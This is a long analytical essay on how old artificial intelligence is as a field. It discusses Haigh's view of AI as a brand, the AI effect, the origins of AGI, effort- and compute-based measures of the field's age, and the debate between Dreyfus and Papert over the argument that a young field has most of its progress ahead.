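Haigh concludes that AI is best understood as a brand. McCarthy and his colleagues used the name to connect their work with a grand aim and win support, and later researchers applied it to work that had little technical connection with theirs. Haigh does not mean this as an insult, and says in his lecture slides that all disciplines are brands in a sense, but that AI is unusually vague about which methods it refers to. A brand can also outlast its original products, as IBM's and Nokia's have.

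Haigh's best evidence is pairs of similar methods, only one of which was called AI. In 1968 a team programming a robot called Shakey published A*, an algorithm for finding the shortest route between two points. Its three inventors became prominent in AI, where A* is now a standard technique. Edsger Dijkstra had earlier published a closely related algorithm for the same problem, and nobody called it AI. Haigh thinks the difference had more to do with people, institutions and funding than with the mathematics. Linear programming, a method for finding the best plan among too many to check one by one, was never called AI either.

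The second kind of evidence is how little the AI of the last century shares with the AI of this one. Programmers used to write down rules, and the program searched through possible steps using rules of thumb. Systems now train on large amounts of data to make statistical predictions, and their knowledge is spread across the strengths of their connections. Funding has moved from governments to investors, and the work has moved from universities to companies. Haigh lists fewer things that stayed the same, including the hype and the loose connection between the technology and human thought.

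Haigh also compares AI with names in business computing, which usually fall out of use. "Electronic data processing" gave way to "management information systems", and later to "knowledge management". But AI came back stronger after disappointing people for decades. The closest parallel he finds is the "cashless society", which was fashionable in the 1970s, the 1990s and the 2010s, perhaps because it is so vague about what will replace cash.

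Haigh has restated the thesis since his column series ended in February 2025. In the abstract of a November 2025 talk, he describes a "rotating cast of technologies" only loosely connected to one another or to human thought. He now grants that the brand has very recently come to mean a set of widely usable technologies. He also says in the abstract that none of them has come close to human-like intelligence. That claim is much more contested, but the brand thesis does not depend on it. In January 2026 he discussed the subject on TWiT's podcast *Welcome to the Pitt* (2026), under the heading "A Brand or a Breakthrough?" He has also been turning the columns into a short book, provisionally titled *Artificial Intelligence: The History of a Brand*.

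The linguist Emily Bender goes further. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article for an Oxford encyclopedia, she writes that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She regards it as marketing from the start. In her view, using one name for protein-structure prediction, chess programs and chatbots suggests that a single flexible machine does all these things, when each is a separate system built for its purpose. This last point is weaker for the large language models of 2026, since people use the same model to write code, translate and answer questions. It still holds for the name as a whole, which also covers chess programs and protein-structure prediction.

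### The case for one field

A field can change its methods and remain one field, as medicine did when doctors gave up bloodletting. The brand thesis therefore does not by itself rule out a single age for AI. But something other than shared methods would have to hold the field together, and there are three candidates.

The name has been applied to the field's institutions. Researchers founded a special interest group for AI within the Association for Computing Machinery in 1966 and an independent American association in 1979. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (2023), in Communications of the ACM, Haigh argues that the community grew steadily through the 1970s, which many histories describe as a period of collapse. On the page for his *AI History Project*, he says he found "very little technical continuity" in the work, but that AI was also an ordinary academic subfield with courses, journals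 and textbooks. The institutions are continuous, but for decades neural network researchers worked outside them. Bender's list of the field's main conferences includes the one on neural information processing, which started in 1987 and which many researchers preferred to the AI meetings.

The second is the mixture of approaches. Mark Liberman and Ken Church, who both research language and computing, distinguish AI as applied logic, as applied statistics and as applied neural nets. In his Language Log post, Liberman says that these ideas "have been in play together from the start", as the mix of topics in the 1955 proposal suggests. Haigh is sure that the approaches that dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s owed nothing to statistics. The two views are compatible, because Liberman is describing which ideas existed, while Haigh is describing which ideas the people called AI researchers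 used. Liberman and Church are probably right that the ideas have a continuous history, but for some forty years most of the history of neural networks took place under other names.

The third is the aim. The 1955 proposal included self-improvement among its topics, and Bill Benzon, commenting on Liberman's post, noticed that it is still an ambition of AI researchers. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to replace people in any function in an organisation, and the heads of today's AI companies make similar claims. In between, much of the field gave up the aim or stopped mentioning it. Winston wrote in his 1977 textbook that the goals of AI were to make computers more useful and to understand the principles that make intelligence possible. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who later led MIT's AI laboratory, complained that "nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence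 any more".

Some early neural network researchers may never have shared the aim. *Weird A.I.* (Lindquist, 2026) argues that they deliberately made room for intuition, emotion and nonrational thought, while standard histories describe computing as a project of calculation and control.

Luc Steels, Ann Dooms and Remi van Trijp, in *History of Ideas in the Science of AI* (2026), describe AI as a web of research threads in which ideas appear, combine, change and sometimes fade. This is a middle position between calling AI one field and calling it merely a name, and it fits the evidence best. It means that the threads have different ages, and that the 70 years since 1956 is the age of the name and the institutions that grew up around it.

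### The AI effect

Some work has also stopped being called artificial intelligence because it succeeded. People tend to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, a tendency known as the AI effect. Larry Tesler, a researcher at Xerox PARC, described it as "intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". People often repeat the remark with "AI" in place of "intelligence", which makes it a claim about the field as well as the mind.

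The effect follows partly from how researchers defined the field. Simon, for example, did not count payroll calculation as thinking. Haigh points out in Communications of the ACM that if AI means programming computers to do what existing methods cannot, the field must shrink every time those methods improve. Rich's 1983 textbook defined AI as the study of how to make computers do things that people, for the moment, do better. By that definition, any problem that AI researchers solve completely is no longer part of AI.

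Chess is the standard example. The first chess programs could barely finish a game, but programs on a phone can now beat grandmasters. Haigh observes that people decided chess does not need intelligence, rather than declaring computers our intellectual superiors. They decided the same about planning a route. Similarly, the historian Stephanie Dick has shown that later theorem provers were far more capable than Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist, but their makers did not claim to imitate human reasoning and did not call the programs AI.

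Dropping solved problems from what counts as AI makes the field look less finished than it is. Suppose researchers solve four of ten problems. If everyone then stops counting those four as AI, the field appears to have six problems and no solutions. Anyone who judges AI's progress by what people currently call AI will therefore tend to find it near its beginning, whatever the date. This makes the argument from youth look stronger, but a change in labels is no evidence of how much work remains.

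Some successful work went without the name for reasons other than the AI effect. Business rules stopped being called AI because the label had become embarrassing, and Jelinek's speech recognition work at IBM was never called AI. Since the 2010s, people have also been applying the name to solved problems. Bender's list of what people now call AI includes chess programs, machine translation, automatic transcription and the systems that recommend products. This has the opposite result of crediting the field with successes that belonged to others at the time.

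### Artificial general intelligence

By the 1990s the term "artificial intelligence" no longer implied an attempt to build a machine with the full range of human abilities, so researchers attempting that needed another term. "Artificial general intelligence" was in use by 1997, when it appeared in Mark Gubrud's paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that would match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could do almost any industrial or military work that would otherwise need human intelligence.

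Gubrud's use attracted little attention. In the early 2000s the AI researcher Ben Goertzel needed a title for a collection of papers on building machines with general intelligence, and his former colleague Shane Legg suggested the same phrase. The book came out in 2007 as *Artificial General Intelligence*. The word "general" distinguished its subject from "narrow AI", programs that do one particular task, which by then were most of what the field produced.

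Legg went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind in 2010, and Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, credits him with popularizing the idea of AGI. Haigh calls AGI a revival of the field's early dream, which AI researchers had gradually moved away from. Turing and Simon had shared that dream.

The term "AGI" also settles an ambiguity in "artificial intelligence". Bender asks whether a system counts as AI when it can do something that only people could do before, or only when it can do anything people can. "Artificial intelligence" has meant both, but AGI means only the second. That gives the field a possible endpoint, which the shifting meaning of "AI" cannot. However, Yann LeCun, who helped to develop the neural networks that read cheques in the 1990s, considers the concept of AGI meaningless.

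## How old the field is, by different counts

In 2026, artificial intelligence is 83 years old if counted from 1943, 76 from 1950, 70 from 1956 and 14 from 2012. Each starting date reflects a different idea of what the field is.

### Starting dates

People who count from 1943 start with McCulloch and Pitts's idealised neurons. They have to assume that a field can begin with an idea, before a group forms to work on it, and that the neural network was the idea that mattered. People who count from Turing's 1950 paper put the aim of matching human intelligence first. That aim suits both the 1955 proposal and AGI, but much of the field dropped it for decades, so 1950 is an awkward start date for continuous work.

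People usually date the field from 1956, which assumes that a field begins when people start organising under its name. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson's report for the funder Open Philanthropy on when AGI might arrive, notes that most people place the start at Dartmouth, and it mainly counts from there. McCarthy dated the first continuous work to 1954, which would make the field 72 years old.

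People who date the field from 2012, when AlexNet won an image recognition competition, treat today's dominant method as the field and everything earlier as its prehistory. People who choose 1943 also see AI as essentially neural networks, but they count from the idea rather than from the result that won over investors.

Davidson considers dating the field from when success first became possible. He supposes that developers would need to run an AGI for at least two weeks to debug it, and that it would need about as much computation as a human brain. He estimates that this would take about 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2020, took about 300 times as many, so developers had passed the threshold only recently. On this view, the people at Dartmouth could not have succeeded however clever they were. Davidson does not literally believe the hypothesis,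 and the brain estimate behind it is very uncertain, but the hypothesis is a reasonable objection to counting every year since 1956 as a year of serious attempts.

### Physics, molecular biology and aviation

Physics has no founding year either. It is 339 years old counting from Newton's *Principia* of 1687, or 388 counting from Galileo's *Two New Sciences* of 1638. Powered flight is 123 years old if it began with the Wright brothers in 1903, though balloonists had been flying since 1783.

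Molecular biology is the closest match. Warren Weaver coined the name in a 1938 Rockefeller Foundation report, which makes it 88 years old. Many people would count instead from the discovery of DNA's double helix in 1953, which makes the field 73, three years older than AI.

AI is about a fifth as old as physics, a little over half as old as powered flight, and roughly the same age as molecular biology. The choice of starting date matters much more for AI than for physics. Dating physics from Newton instead of Galileo makes it 13 per cent younger, while dating AI from 2012 instead of 1943 makes it 83 per cent younger.

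### People and papers

Calendar age counts a year in which ten people worked on AI the same as a year in which a hundred thousand did. Another measure is the total work done in the field, which might be called its effort age.

The 1955 proposers planned for ten participants at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, quotes the early AI historian Pamela McCorduck, who compared the "10 Dartmouth pioneers" with the nearly 1,000 people who registered for the field's international conference in 1977. That is a hundredfold increase in 21 years, or about 25 per cent a year. It overstates the growth somewhat, because the workshop was by invitation and anyone could register for the conference. Counting the twenty or so people who attended the workshop gives about 20 per cent a year.

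Membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), grew at a similar rate. It rose from 1,241 in 1973, about twice the 1969 figure, to 3,500 by mid-1978, or about 23 per cent a year. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 per cent between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART.

These are rough measures of effort. Joining a group takes much less commitment than doing research, and SIGART's bulletin later described part of the AI community as people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. The membership figures also probably leave out many people who worked on neural networks under other names.

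The same problem affects later counts. The 1977 meeting was the International Joint Conference on AI. According to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, it drew 2,370 people in 2025. By that measure the field has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1977. But NeurIPS, the conference on neural information processing, drew 26,380, and the major AI conferences together drew 101,120, counting people who took part online. Most of the growth happened at meetings other than the one that carried the field's name in the 1970s.

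Stanford HAI's publication counts avoid some of this problem, because it uses software to sort English-language papers by topic, whatever their authors call their work. It counted about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, an average growth of 8.8 per cent a year. Growth in 2024 was slower, at 6.3 per cent. AI now accounts for 40.9 per cent of all computer science publications.

Nobody seems to have a good count of AI researchers over the whole period. Davidson looked for one but had to use papers as a stand-in. The 2019 AI Index reported that the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown by 11.4 per cent a year for twenty years, so he estimated that the number of researchers had grown by 11 per cent a year. Other sources suggested rates from 3 to 21 per cent.

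### Half of all the work

Suppose effort grows by a factor r each year, and call last year's effort one unit. The year before had 1/r units, the year before that 1/r², and so on, for a total of r/(r − 1) units. Last year therefore accounts for 1 − 1/r of all the effort ever spent, and the last k years account for 1 − 1/rᵏ. That share is one half when k = ln 2 / ln r, which is also the time effort takes to double.

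At 11 per cent growth (r = 1.11), the last year accounts for about 10 per cent of all researcher-years, and the last 6.6 years account for half. If growth had been steady at that rate since 1956, 77 per cent of the work would have been done since 2012 and only 2.5 per cent in the first 35 years, which make up half of the field's calendar age. Those years included the Logic Theorist, the perceptron, the expert systems boom and back-propagation.

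The total, r/(r − 1) units, can also be read as an age. At 11 per cent growth it is about 10, so today's researchers would need about ten years to do as much work as has been done since the field began. A field can therefore be 70 years old by the calendar and about ten by effort. The result depends on the growth rate. At 8.8 per cent, the recent rate for publications, the effort age is about 12 years, and half of the work was done in the last 8.2. At 3 per cent, the low end of Davidson's range, the most recent half of the work took 23 years, and at 21 per cent, the high end, it took less than four.

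AI is less unusual than it may seem in having done most of its work recently. Davidson puts the average growth of the research workforce in the United States from 1930 to 2014 at 4.3 per cent a year. A field that grew at that rate would have done half of its work in the last 16 or 17 years, and its effort age would be about 24. If physics grew at that rate, it is nearly five times as old as AI in years but only about two and a half times as old in effort.

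Effort age stays the same while the field grows at a steady rate. At 11 per cent a year, the total work done always equals about ten years of work at the current level. In 1996, as now, half of all AI research had happened in the previous six or seven years. This is true both early and late in the course of a steadily growing field, so it doesn't show which stage the field has reached.

### Compute

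Researchers now hand programming tasks to AI agents, so a count of human researchers leaves out part of the work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, reports in *Data Insights* that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at public prices, has recently been doubling about every month. Spending is a poor guide to how much useful work the agents do.

Some people prefer to measure effort by compute, the amount of calculation used to build or run AI systems. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train the most advanced language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, 80 per cent of all the compute ever used for such training was used in the last year. Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence interval for the growth rate is fourfold to sixfold, which gives a share between 75 and 83 per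 cent. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020, and training Grok 4, the largest run known to Epoch AI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025. That is an increase of about 1,700 times in five years, or 4.4 times a year, which is within that interval.

The largest training runs have grown faster than AI computing as a whole, so their growth does not show that 80 per cent of all AI computing happened in the last year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the total computing power of the world's AI chips tripled during 2025, while OpenAI's roughly quadrupled. At the end of that year, OpenAI had only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working supply. Together with Anthropic, xAI and the main AI laboratories at Google and Meta, it probably had less than half. Much of the rest runs other companies' models or systems such as those that choose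 what people see on social media.

If people use the chips about as heavily each year, threefold annual growth means that two thirds of all computing on AI chips happened in the last year, and half of it in the last seven or eight months. Stanford HAI gives a similar growth rate for the stock, 3.3 times a year since 2022. But Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the stock's growth slows to 2.5 times a year, the last year's share will fall to 60 per cent.

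The compute used in training runs cannot grow faster than the world's total AI compute forever. Epoch AI considers a case in which Anthropic and OpenAI together start with 20 per cent of that total and quadruple their compute every year while the total triples. Within five years they would need about 80 per cent of the world's AI compute. After that, their growth would depend on how fast manufacturers could make chips.

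Compute also overstates research effort, because much of it goes into answering customers' questions with finished models. It also grows without any extra effort, because hardware gets cheaper. Davidson estimates that the price of computing fell by a factor of about 100 billion between 1956 and 2020, which means a dollar bought 49 per cent more calculation each year. Epoch AI finds the same rate for AI chips since 2023. At that rate, a laboratory that had spent the same amount on computers every year since 1956 would have done about a third of its total calculation in the last year.

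The table applies the two formulas to the main growth rates.

| Measure of effort | Growth per year | Share of the total in the last year | Period holding the most recent half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in all US research, 1930–2014 | 4.3% | 4% | 16.5 years |
| AI publications, 2013–2024 | 8.8% | 8% | 8.2 years |
| AI researchers, estimated from papers | 11% | 10% | 6.6 years |
| Computing power of the world's AI chips, 2025 | 3 times | 67% | 7.6 months |
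| Largest language-model training runs, since 2020 | 5 times | 80% | 5.2 months |

### Effort is not progress

All of these figures measure what people put in, and a researcher-year in 2025 may have achieved much less than one in 1965. Researchers tend to find the easier ideas first, so later ones can take more work. Davidson points to the twentieth century, when the number of researchers rose exponentially while the rate of technological growth stayed roughly constant.

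In Davidson's simple model of this, the level of technology, A, increases each year by δ × L × A^φ, where L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. Earlier discoveries make new ones easier to find if φ is positive and harder if it is negative. Davidson assumes only that φ is below 1, since otherwise the growing number of researchers would have made technology grow faster and faster.

Solving the equation shows that the level of technology is proportional to total researcher-years raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). If φ is 0, technology grows in proportion to total work, so the most recent half of the work produced half of the technology. If φ is −1, technology grows as the square root of total work, and the recent half produced 29 per cent of it. If φ is 0.5, the recent half produced 75 per cent.

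Davidson also assumes that each 1 per cent rise in the level of technology is a similar amount of real progress, however advanced the technology already is. In his model, every doubling of total work therefore counts equally, whether from ten researcher-years to twenty or from one million to two million. At steady growth of 11 per cent a year, total work has doubled nearly 14 times since the end of the field's first year. The latest doubling, over the last 6.6 years, accounts for half of the work but only about a fourteenth of the progress. Because the doublings come at a steady pace, each calendar year brings about the same amount of progress, so calendar age is a fair measure after all. Davidson acknowledges that the assumption is not trivial, but he prefers it because he is unsure, by several factors of ten, how much work AGI will take.

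The direct evidence from AI is mixed. Davidson cites an OpenAI analysis of ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, which found that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 44 over seven years. Efficiency therefore doubled about 5.5 times while total researcher-years doubled about once. The returns to research were clearly not diminishing in this case, but it is a single task, and the researchers had far more computing power to experiment with than before.

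Compute has brought less impressive returns. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single capability score, and the best model's score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024. Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If both trends hold, every further 14 points will take about five times as much compute as the previous 14. Returns measured in points would then fall steeply, but a point doesn't represent a fixed amount of practical value, and later points may be more useful to the people who use the models.

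## The argument that a young field is near its beginning

Nobody can read a forecast off an age, whether the age counts years or work done. Someone has to add an argument, and the argument from youth has four steps:

1. AI is young.
2. Fields of that age are near the start of their course.
3. Fields near their start have most of their progress ahead.
4. So people should expect large advances in AI.

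AI is young compared with physics, but about as old as molecular biology and more than thirty years older than the web. Its effort age is only about ten years, but that figure reflects the field's growth rate and doesn't support step 2.

Step 3 is either true by definition or doubtful. If "near the start" means that little of the eventual progress has happened, then most of it must lie ahead, and the argument depends on showing that AI is in that position. If it means only that few years have gone by, then step 3 is false for fields that make their progress early. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Dreyfus (1965), quotes an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's survey of machine translation. Researchers solved many problems quickly in the first years and came to feel that a working system was close, but Bar-Hillel thought that these were the easy problems and that the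 few left over were very hard. A field like that is still young after its period of quick progress has ended.

That leaves step 2, which people rarely state. It can support a conclusion about AI only if it is true of fields in general.

### Promise, excuse, patience and caution

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig open their textbook by describing AI as one of the newest fields in science and engineering. They write that a physics student might reasonably feel that Galileo, Newton and Einstein have taken all the good ideas, whereas AI "still has openings for several full-time Einsteins and Edisons".

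Physics is an awkward example for the argument that a young field has more room for an Einstein. Counting from Newton's *Principia*, physics was 218 years old, three times the age of AI, when Einstein published his four revolutionary papers in 1905. Physics Today's *Why No New Einstein* attributes the big advances in physics to unusually creative and independent people who ask new questions, and criticizes leading American departments for ignoring deep problems such as the foundations of quantum mechanics. If that is right, the opportunities for such advances depend on whether a field lets people work on something no senior colleague is working on, which an old field can do as well as a young one. AI, with 258,000 publications in 2024, may offer fewer of these opportunities than its age suggests.

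A field's youth can also excuse its failures. In 1968 Seymour Papert, Minsky's co-author at MIT, replied to Hubert Dreyfus, who had argued that AI was stagnating. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Papert objected that Dreyfus was judging all digital computers by "the puny machines of the first decade of computer technology". He suggested that a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might succeed where those had failed. This was a good excuse because Papert specified what was missing, so people could later check whether supplying it helped. Saying only that the field is still young doesn't specify what is missing, so researchers can keep using that excuse however old the field gets.

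*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion, which people tend to confuse. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models, and innovation is the development of products that use them. Adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption spreads, which may require new laws, new norms and differently organised firms. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform most fields even if the methods keep improving quickly. In their account the use of AI is young, but their argument doesn't depend on the age of the field or its methods.

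McCarthy (1987) drew caution from the same premise. In *AI: The Second Wave*, he answered written interview questions, one of which described AI as "new as a science" but obviously making enormous strides. He replied that there were "conceptual problems not even formulated". When people asked him when programs would have human-level intelligence, he could only say between 5 and 500 years. For comparison, he noted that it had taken a hundred years to get from Mendel to the genetic code.

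McCarthy and the textbook agree that the subject is immature but draw opposite lessons from it. Researchers cannot count the remaining problems if they have not yet formulated some of them, so immaturity ought to widen a forecast without moving it in either direction. McCarthy's range spans a factor of a hundred. He was willing to be specific about smaller things, such as household servant robots, which he doubted anyone would have within 50 years.

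For the field's fiftieth anniversary, in 2006, a newsletter on the site of the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's collected memories and predictions from 89 people, mostly AI researchers. One was James Allen, who had called a 1997 keynote address "AI Growing Up" and told his colleagues that some of them had "oversold the prospects for short-term progress based on initial results". The newsletter's writer was more hopeful, and in 1986 had bet another member of the writer's college that machines would manage human-equivalent conversation within 50 years, by 2036. The two could already dispute who has won, because the answer depends on what counts as "human-equivalent".

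Dartmouth has organised a year of events for the seventieth anniversary of its 1956 workshop. The announcement, Dartmouth News' *Celebrating an AI Milestone and Guiding the Future* (2026), describes a field that "has matured and expanded", but it also presents the main conference as a guide to what follows, under the heading "Setting the Agenda for AI's Next Chapter". The conference, titled "What Must Remain Human?", runs on 29–31 October, and the Rockefeller Foundation is again helping to pay. Dartmouth's *"What Must Remain Human?" Conference* lists questions about a technology already in use, including where AI falls short of human judgement, who is accountable when it fails and what it costs.

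Other events deal more directly with how far the field has to go. Dartmouth's *Signature Events* lists a September lecture by the mathematician David Mumford on what large language models might still need before they can act with agency, and a November panel on whether generative AI is "evolution or revolution". Mostly, though, the organisers use the anniversary to urge caution because the field has matured, whereas McCarthy urged it because the field was still immature.

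### Near the beginning of what?

People call a ten-year-old child young because they know roughly how long people live. Nobody knows how long a field will last, so "early" is meaningful only relative to an endpoint, an event or state that would complete the field's course. People who discuss AI's future have at least four endpoints in mind, and AI is at a different stage on the way to each.

If the endpoint is AGI, how far along the field is depends on when AGI arrives. If it arrives in five years, the field, counted from 1956, is 93 per cent of the way through. If it arrives in 2487, the long end of McCarthy's range for human-level intelligence, the field is 13 per cent of the way through. So a person who says both that AI is at its very beginning and that AGI is a few years off is using a different endpoint for each claim. Usually they mean that the large effects will come after AGI. That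 may be so, but the field's first 70 years have little bearing on it, since the period after AGI has not begun.

Physics sets a calculable limit on how efficient computing can become. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A calculation that takes in two 16-bit numbers and keeps one 16-bit result discards 16 bits, so it must release at least about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip announced in 2022, draws 700 watts and does about 10¹⁵ such calculations a second, or about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules each. That is roughly 15 million times the minimum, so the energy per calculation could halve about 24 more times.

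ENIAC, one of Berkeley's giant brains, was finished in 1946. It drew about 150 kilowatts and did 5,000 additions a second, or 30 joules each. Getting from there to the H100 took about 45 halvings of the energy per operation. On this rough count, engineers have made 45 of 69 possible halvings, and computing is about two thirds of the way to its limit. Counted as a multiple, an improvement of 15 million times is still to come. Both descriptions are correct, but only the second makes computing sound near its beginning. Reaching the limit would not necessarily stop AI from improving, because better methods get more out of the same calculation. A computer that never discarded information could also, in principle, avoid Landauer's minimum.

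The case that AI is at an early stage is strongest when the endpoint is the one Narayanan and Kapoor use, the spread of AI through the economy. The magazine Prospect reports that they have studied attempts to use AI in hospitals to predict medical conditions, and that safety is one of their reasons for expecting slow change. Kapoor's *In 2025, AI Adoption Will Continue to Lag Innovation* borrows the term "innovation fallacy" from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding for the mistake of expecting a general-purpose technology to bring its benefits when it is invented, rather than when many sectors adopt it.

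Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares this picture with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that research and real-world use feed back into each other, so inventors cannot get far ahead of users, as they do in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, the field could reach AGI when AI had hardly begun to spread through the economy, so it would be late in its research but early in its adoption. In June 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, still described AI as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence".

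The last endpoint is a settled science, in which researchers agree on the basic theory and work out its consequences. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn called this "normal science". On the page for his *AI History Project*, Haigh applies the term to AI from the 1960s to the 1980s, and notes that throughout this period people also described AI as a revolution that was always a decade away. So AI has already settled once, around symbolic methods, and become unsettled when neural networks replaced them, which means it has no single path from early to late. It could also reach AGI without settling, if engineers built a system that nobody understood.

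The argument from youth goes wrong most easily when step 2 uses one of these endpoints and step 4 uses another. For example, it is reasonable to say that AI has barely spread through the economy and that most of its economic effect is therefore still to come. But this does not show that language models will keep improving, because a technology can spread for decades after it has stopped improving much.

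### Aviation, fusion and genetics

Optimists like to compare AI to aviation. The Wright brothers made the first powered flight in 1903, and people landed on the Moon in 1969, only 66 years later. Anyone who said in 1910 that flight was near its beginning was right.

Counted from 1956, AI is already older than aviation was at the Moon landing. Aviation reached AI's present age of 70 in 1973, when its most spectacular advances were nearly over. The last astronauts had left the Moon in December 1972, and nobody has walked there since. The speed record for crewed jet aircraft dates from 1976, and airliners fly no faster today than they did in the 1960s. But engineers kept making aeroplanes safer and cheaper, and about ten times as many people now fly each year as in 1973. At 70, aviation was therefore near the end of its gains in speed but still early in its growth in passengers.

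The Moon landing is also an odd thing to credit to the Wright brothers, because wings and propellers need air and no improvement to their aeroplane would have reached the Moon. The Apollo crews went by rocket, which works without air and has a separate history. Russell and Norvig make a similar point about flight, which people achieved once they stopped imitating birds and started using wind tunnels. This favourite example of a young field with great things ahead includes at least two changes of method, which nobody could have predicted from the field's age.

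Pessimists compare AI to fusion power. In the early 1950s, physicists started programmes to get electricity from fusing light atomic nuclei, which makes the field slightly older than AI. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got about 3 megajoules out of a target on which its lasers had delivered about 2, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. No company yet sells electricity from a fusion plant. All of fusion's commercial use is still in the future, so the field is near its beginning in exactly the sense that step 2 requires. That was also true in 1960 and 1990, and it was no reason then to expect a power plant soon.

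The third case, McCarthy's example of genetics, had an uneven start. Mendel published his results in 1866, but other scientists ignored them until 1900, so they did almost no work in the field for about a third of McCarthy's hundred years. In 1936, seventy years after Mendel's paper, the discovery of DNA's double helix was still 17 years away.

At the same calendar age, aviation was just past the last crewed Moon landing, fusion had no commercial product, and geneticists did not know what genes were made of. Step 2 is a claim about what fields of a certain age are generally like, and these three differ in the relevant respect. One could add more fields, but the choice of fields would largely decide the answer, and people who consider AI young seldom include failed fields such as alchemy.

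### Dreyfus and the alchemists

According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation, the research organisation where Newell and Simon had developed their programs, recruited Dreyfus through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, to evaluate its AI work. Dreyfus gave a talk at RAND in August 1964 and published his report in December 1965. He concluded that the researchers had shown that computers could solve certain kinds of problem, but were on the wrong track if they wanted to explain or reproduce intelligence.

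Dreyfus based his argument on a pattern he saw in four areas of research: early success, then confident predictions, then almost no further progress. In game playing, Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960, three years after Simon had forecast that a computer would be world champion within ten years. In problem solving, Newell admitted in 1962 that most of the difficulties in organising such programs remained unsolved to some extent. In translation, researchers had a mechanical dictionary by 1954, but over the next ten years five American government agencies spent about $16 million without getting good machine translations. In pattern recognition, programs could learn to read hand-printed letters, but a programmer usually still had to choose which features the program should look for.

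Defenders of AI could reply that slow progress is still progress. Feigenbaum and his co-editor Julian Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus answered that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim to have made progress toward the Moon. He then asked whether AI's difficulty was like that of approaching the speed of light, where each gain takes more effort than the last but is still in the right direction, or like that of climbing a tree to reach the Moon, which can never succeed however well one climbs.

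He chose the tree because he thought people deal with hard problems in three ways that no digital computer could imitate. They take in things at the edge of their attention, which he called fringe consciousness. A chess player, for example, notices that a rook is undefended without checking every piece on the board. People also tell what is essential in a problem from what is accidental. And they tolerate ambiguity, so they can follow a sentence or act in a situation without first making every part of it exact. He wrote that "the boundary is near". He expected activities that depend on these abilities, such as translating ordinary language or recognising varied and distorted patterns, to remain beyond computers, and he expected only a little progress in chess and Go.

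Dreyfus compared AI researchers to the alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what seemed to be dirt and, encouraged by this success, spent several hundred years trying in vain to turn lead into gold. He imagined an alchemist using Feigenbaum and Feldman's defence of AI, admitting that transformations of base metals were still at the low end but insisting that nobody had ever proved the philosopher's stone to be out of reach. An alchemist could have made this argument in any century. Dreyfus added that people did eventually make gold from lead, but only after abandoning alchemy for chemistry and then nuclear physics. He did not deny that a machine could be intelligent, since he considered the brain a machine of some sort, but he expected researchers to need a computer that was not digital.

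Alchemy is the clearest counterexample to the argument from youth, because no number of years would have brought alchemists nearer to their goal. Their early successes misled them about how close they were. But the comparison fits AI in 1965 poorly in one respect. Alchemists had had centuries, while AI had had nine years and very small computers, so if youth is ever a good excuse, it was one for AI then.

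Newell and Simon criticised Dreyfus's report vigorously. Papert went through it almost line by line, and his best points still apply to anyone who announces a limit to what AI can do. He objected that Dreyfus took the failure of one algorithm as a reason to think that none would work, declared that progress had stopped without asking how to measure it, and drew most of his evidence from early papers in anthologies. Dreyfus had also written that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". While Dreyfus's next paper was in press, Papert arranged for him to play against Richard Greenblatt's new program at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. He protested that he had been describing chess programs at the time, not making a prediction.

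Papert used the defeat to pose a dilemma for Dreyfus. If Greenblatt's program counted as a significant development, then the boundary was further off than Dreyfus had thought. If it did not count because it was not a world champion, then machines could do more than most people can and still be "near" the boundary, and Dreyfus's warning had lost its force.

Papert also offered a different explanation for the apparent stagnation. The pioneers of aviation built whole aeroplanes and flew them, but by the 1960s engineers were solving specific problems of supersonic flight, and hardly any of them could have built an aeroplane alone. He argued that an outsider who judges each researcher by the finished machine will mistake a maturing field for a stagnant one. Papert thus argued in one memo that the computers were still young and that the research was maturing. The two claims are consistent, but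 the second is a weak defence, because a field that really had stalled would look the same to an outsider.

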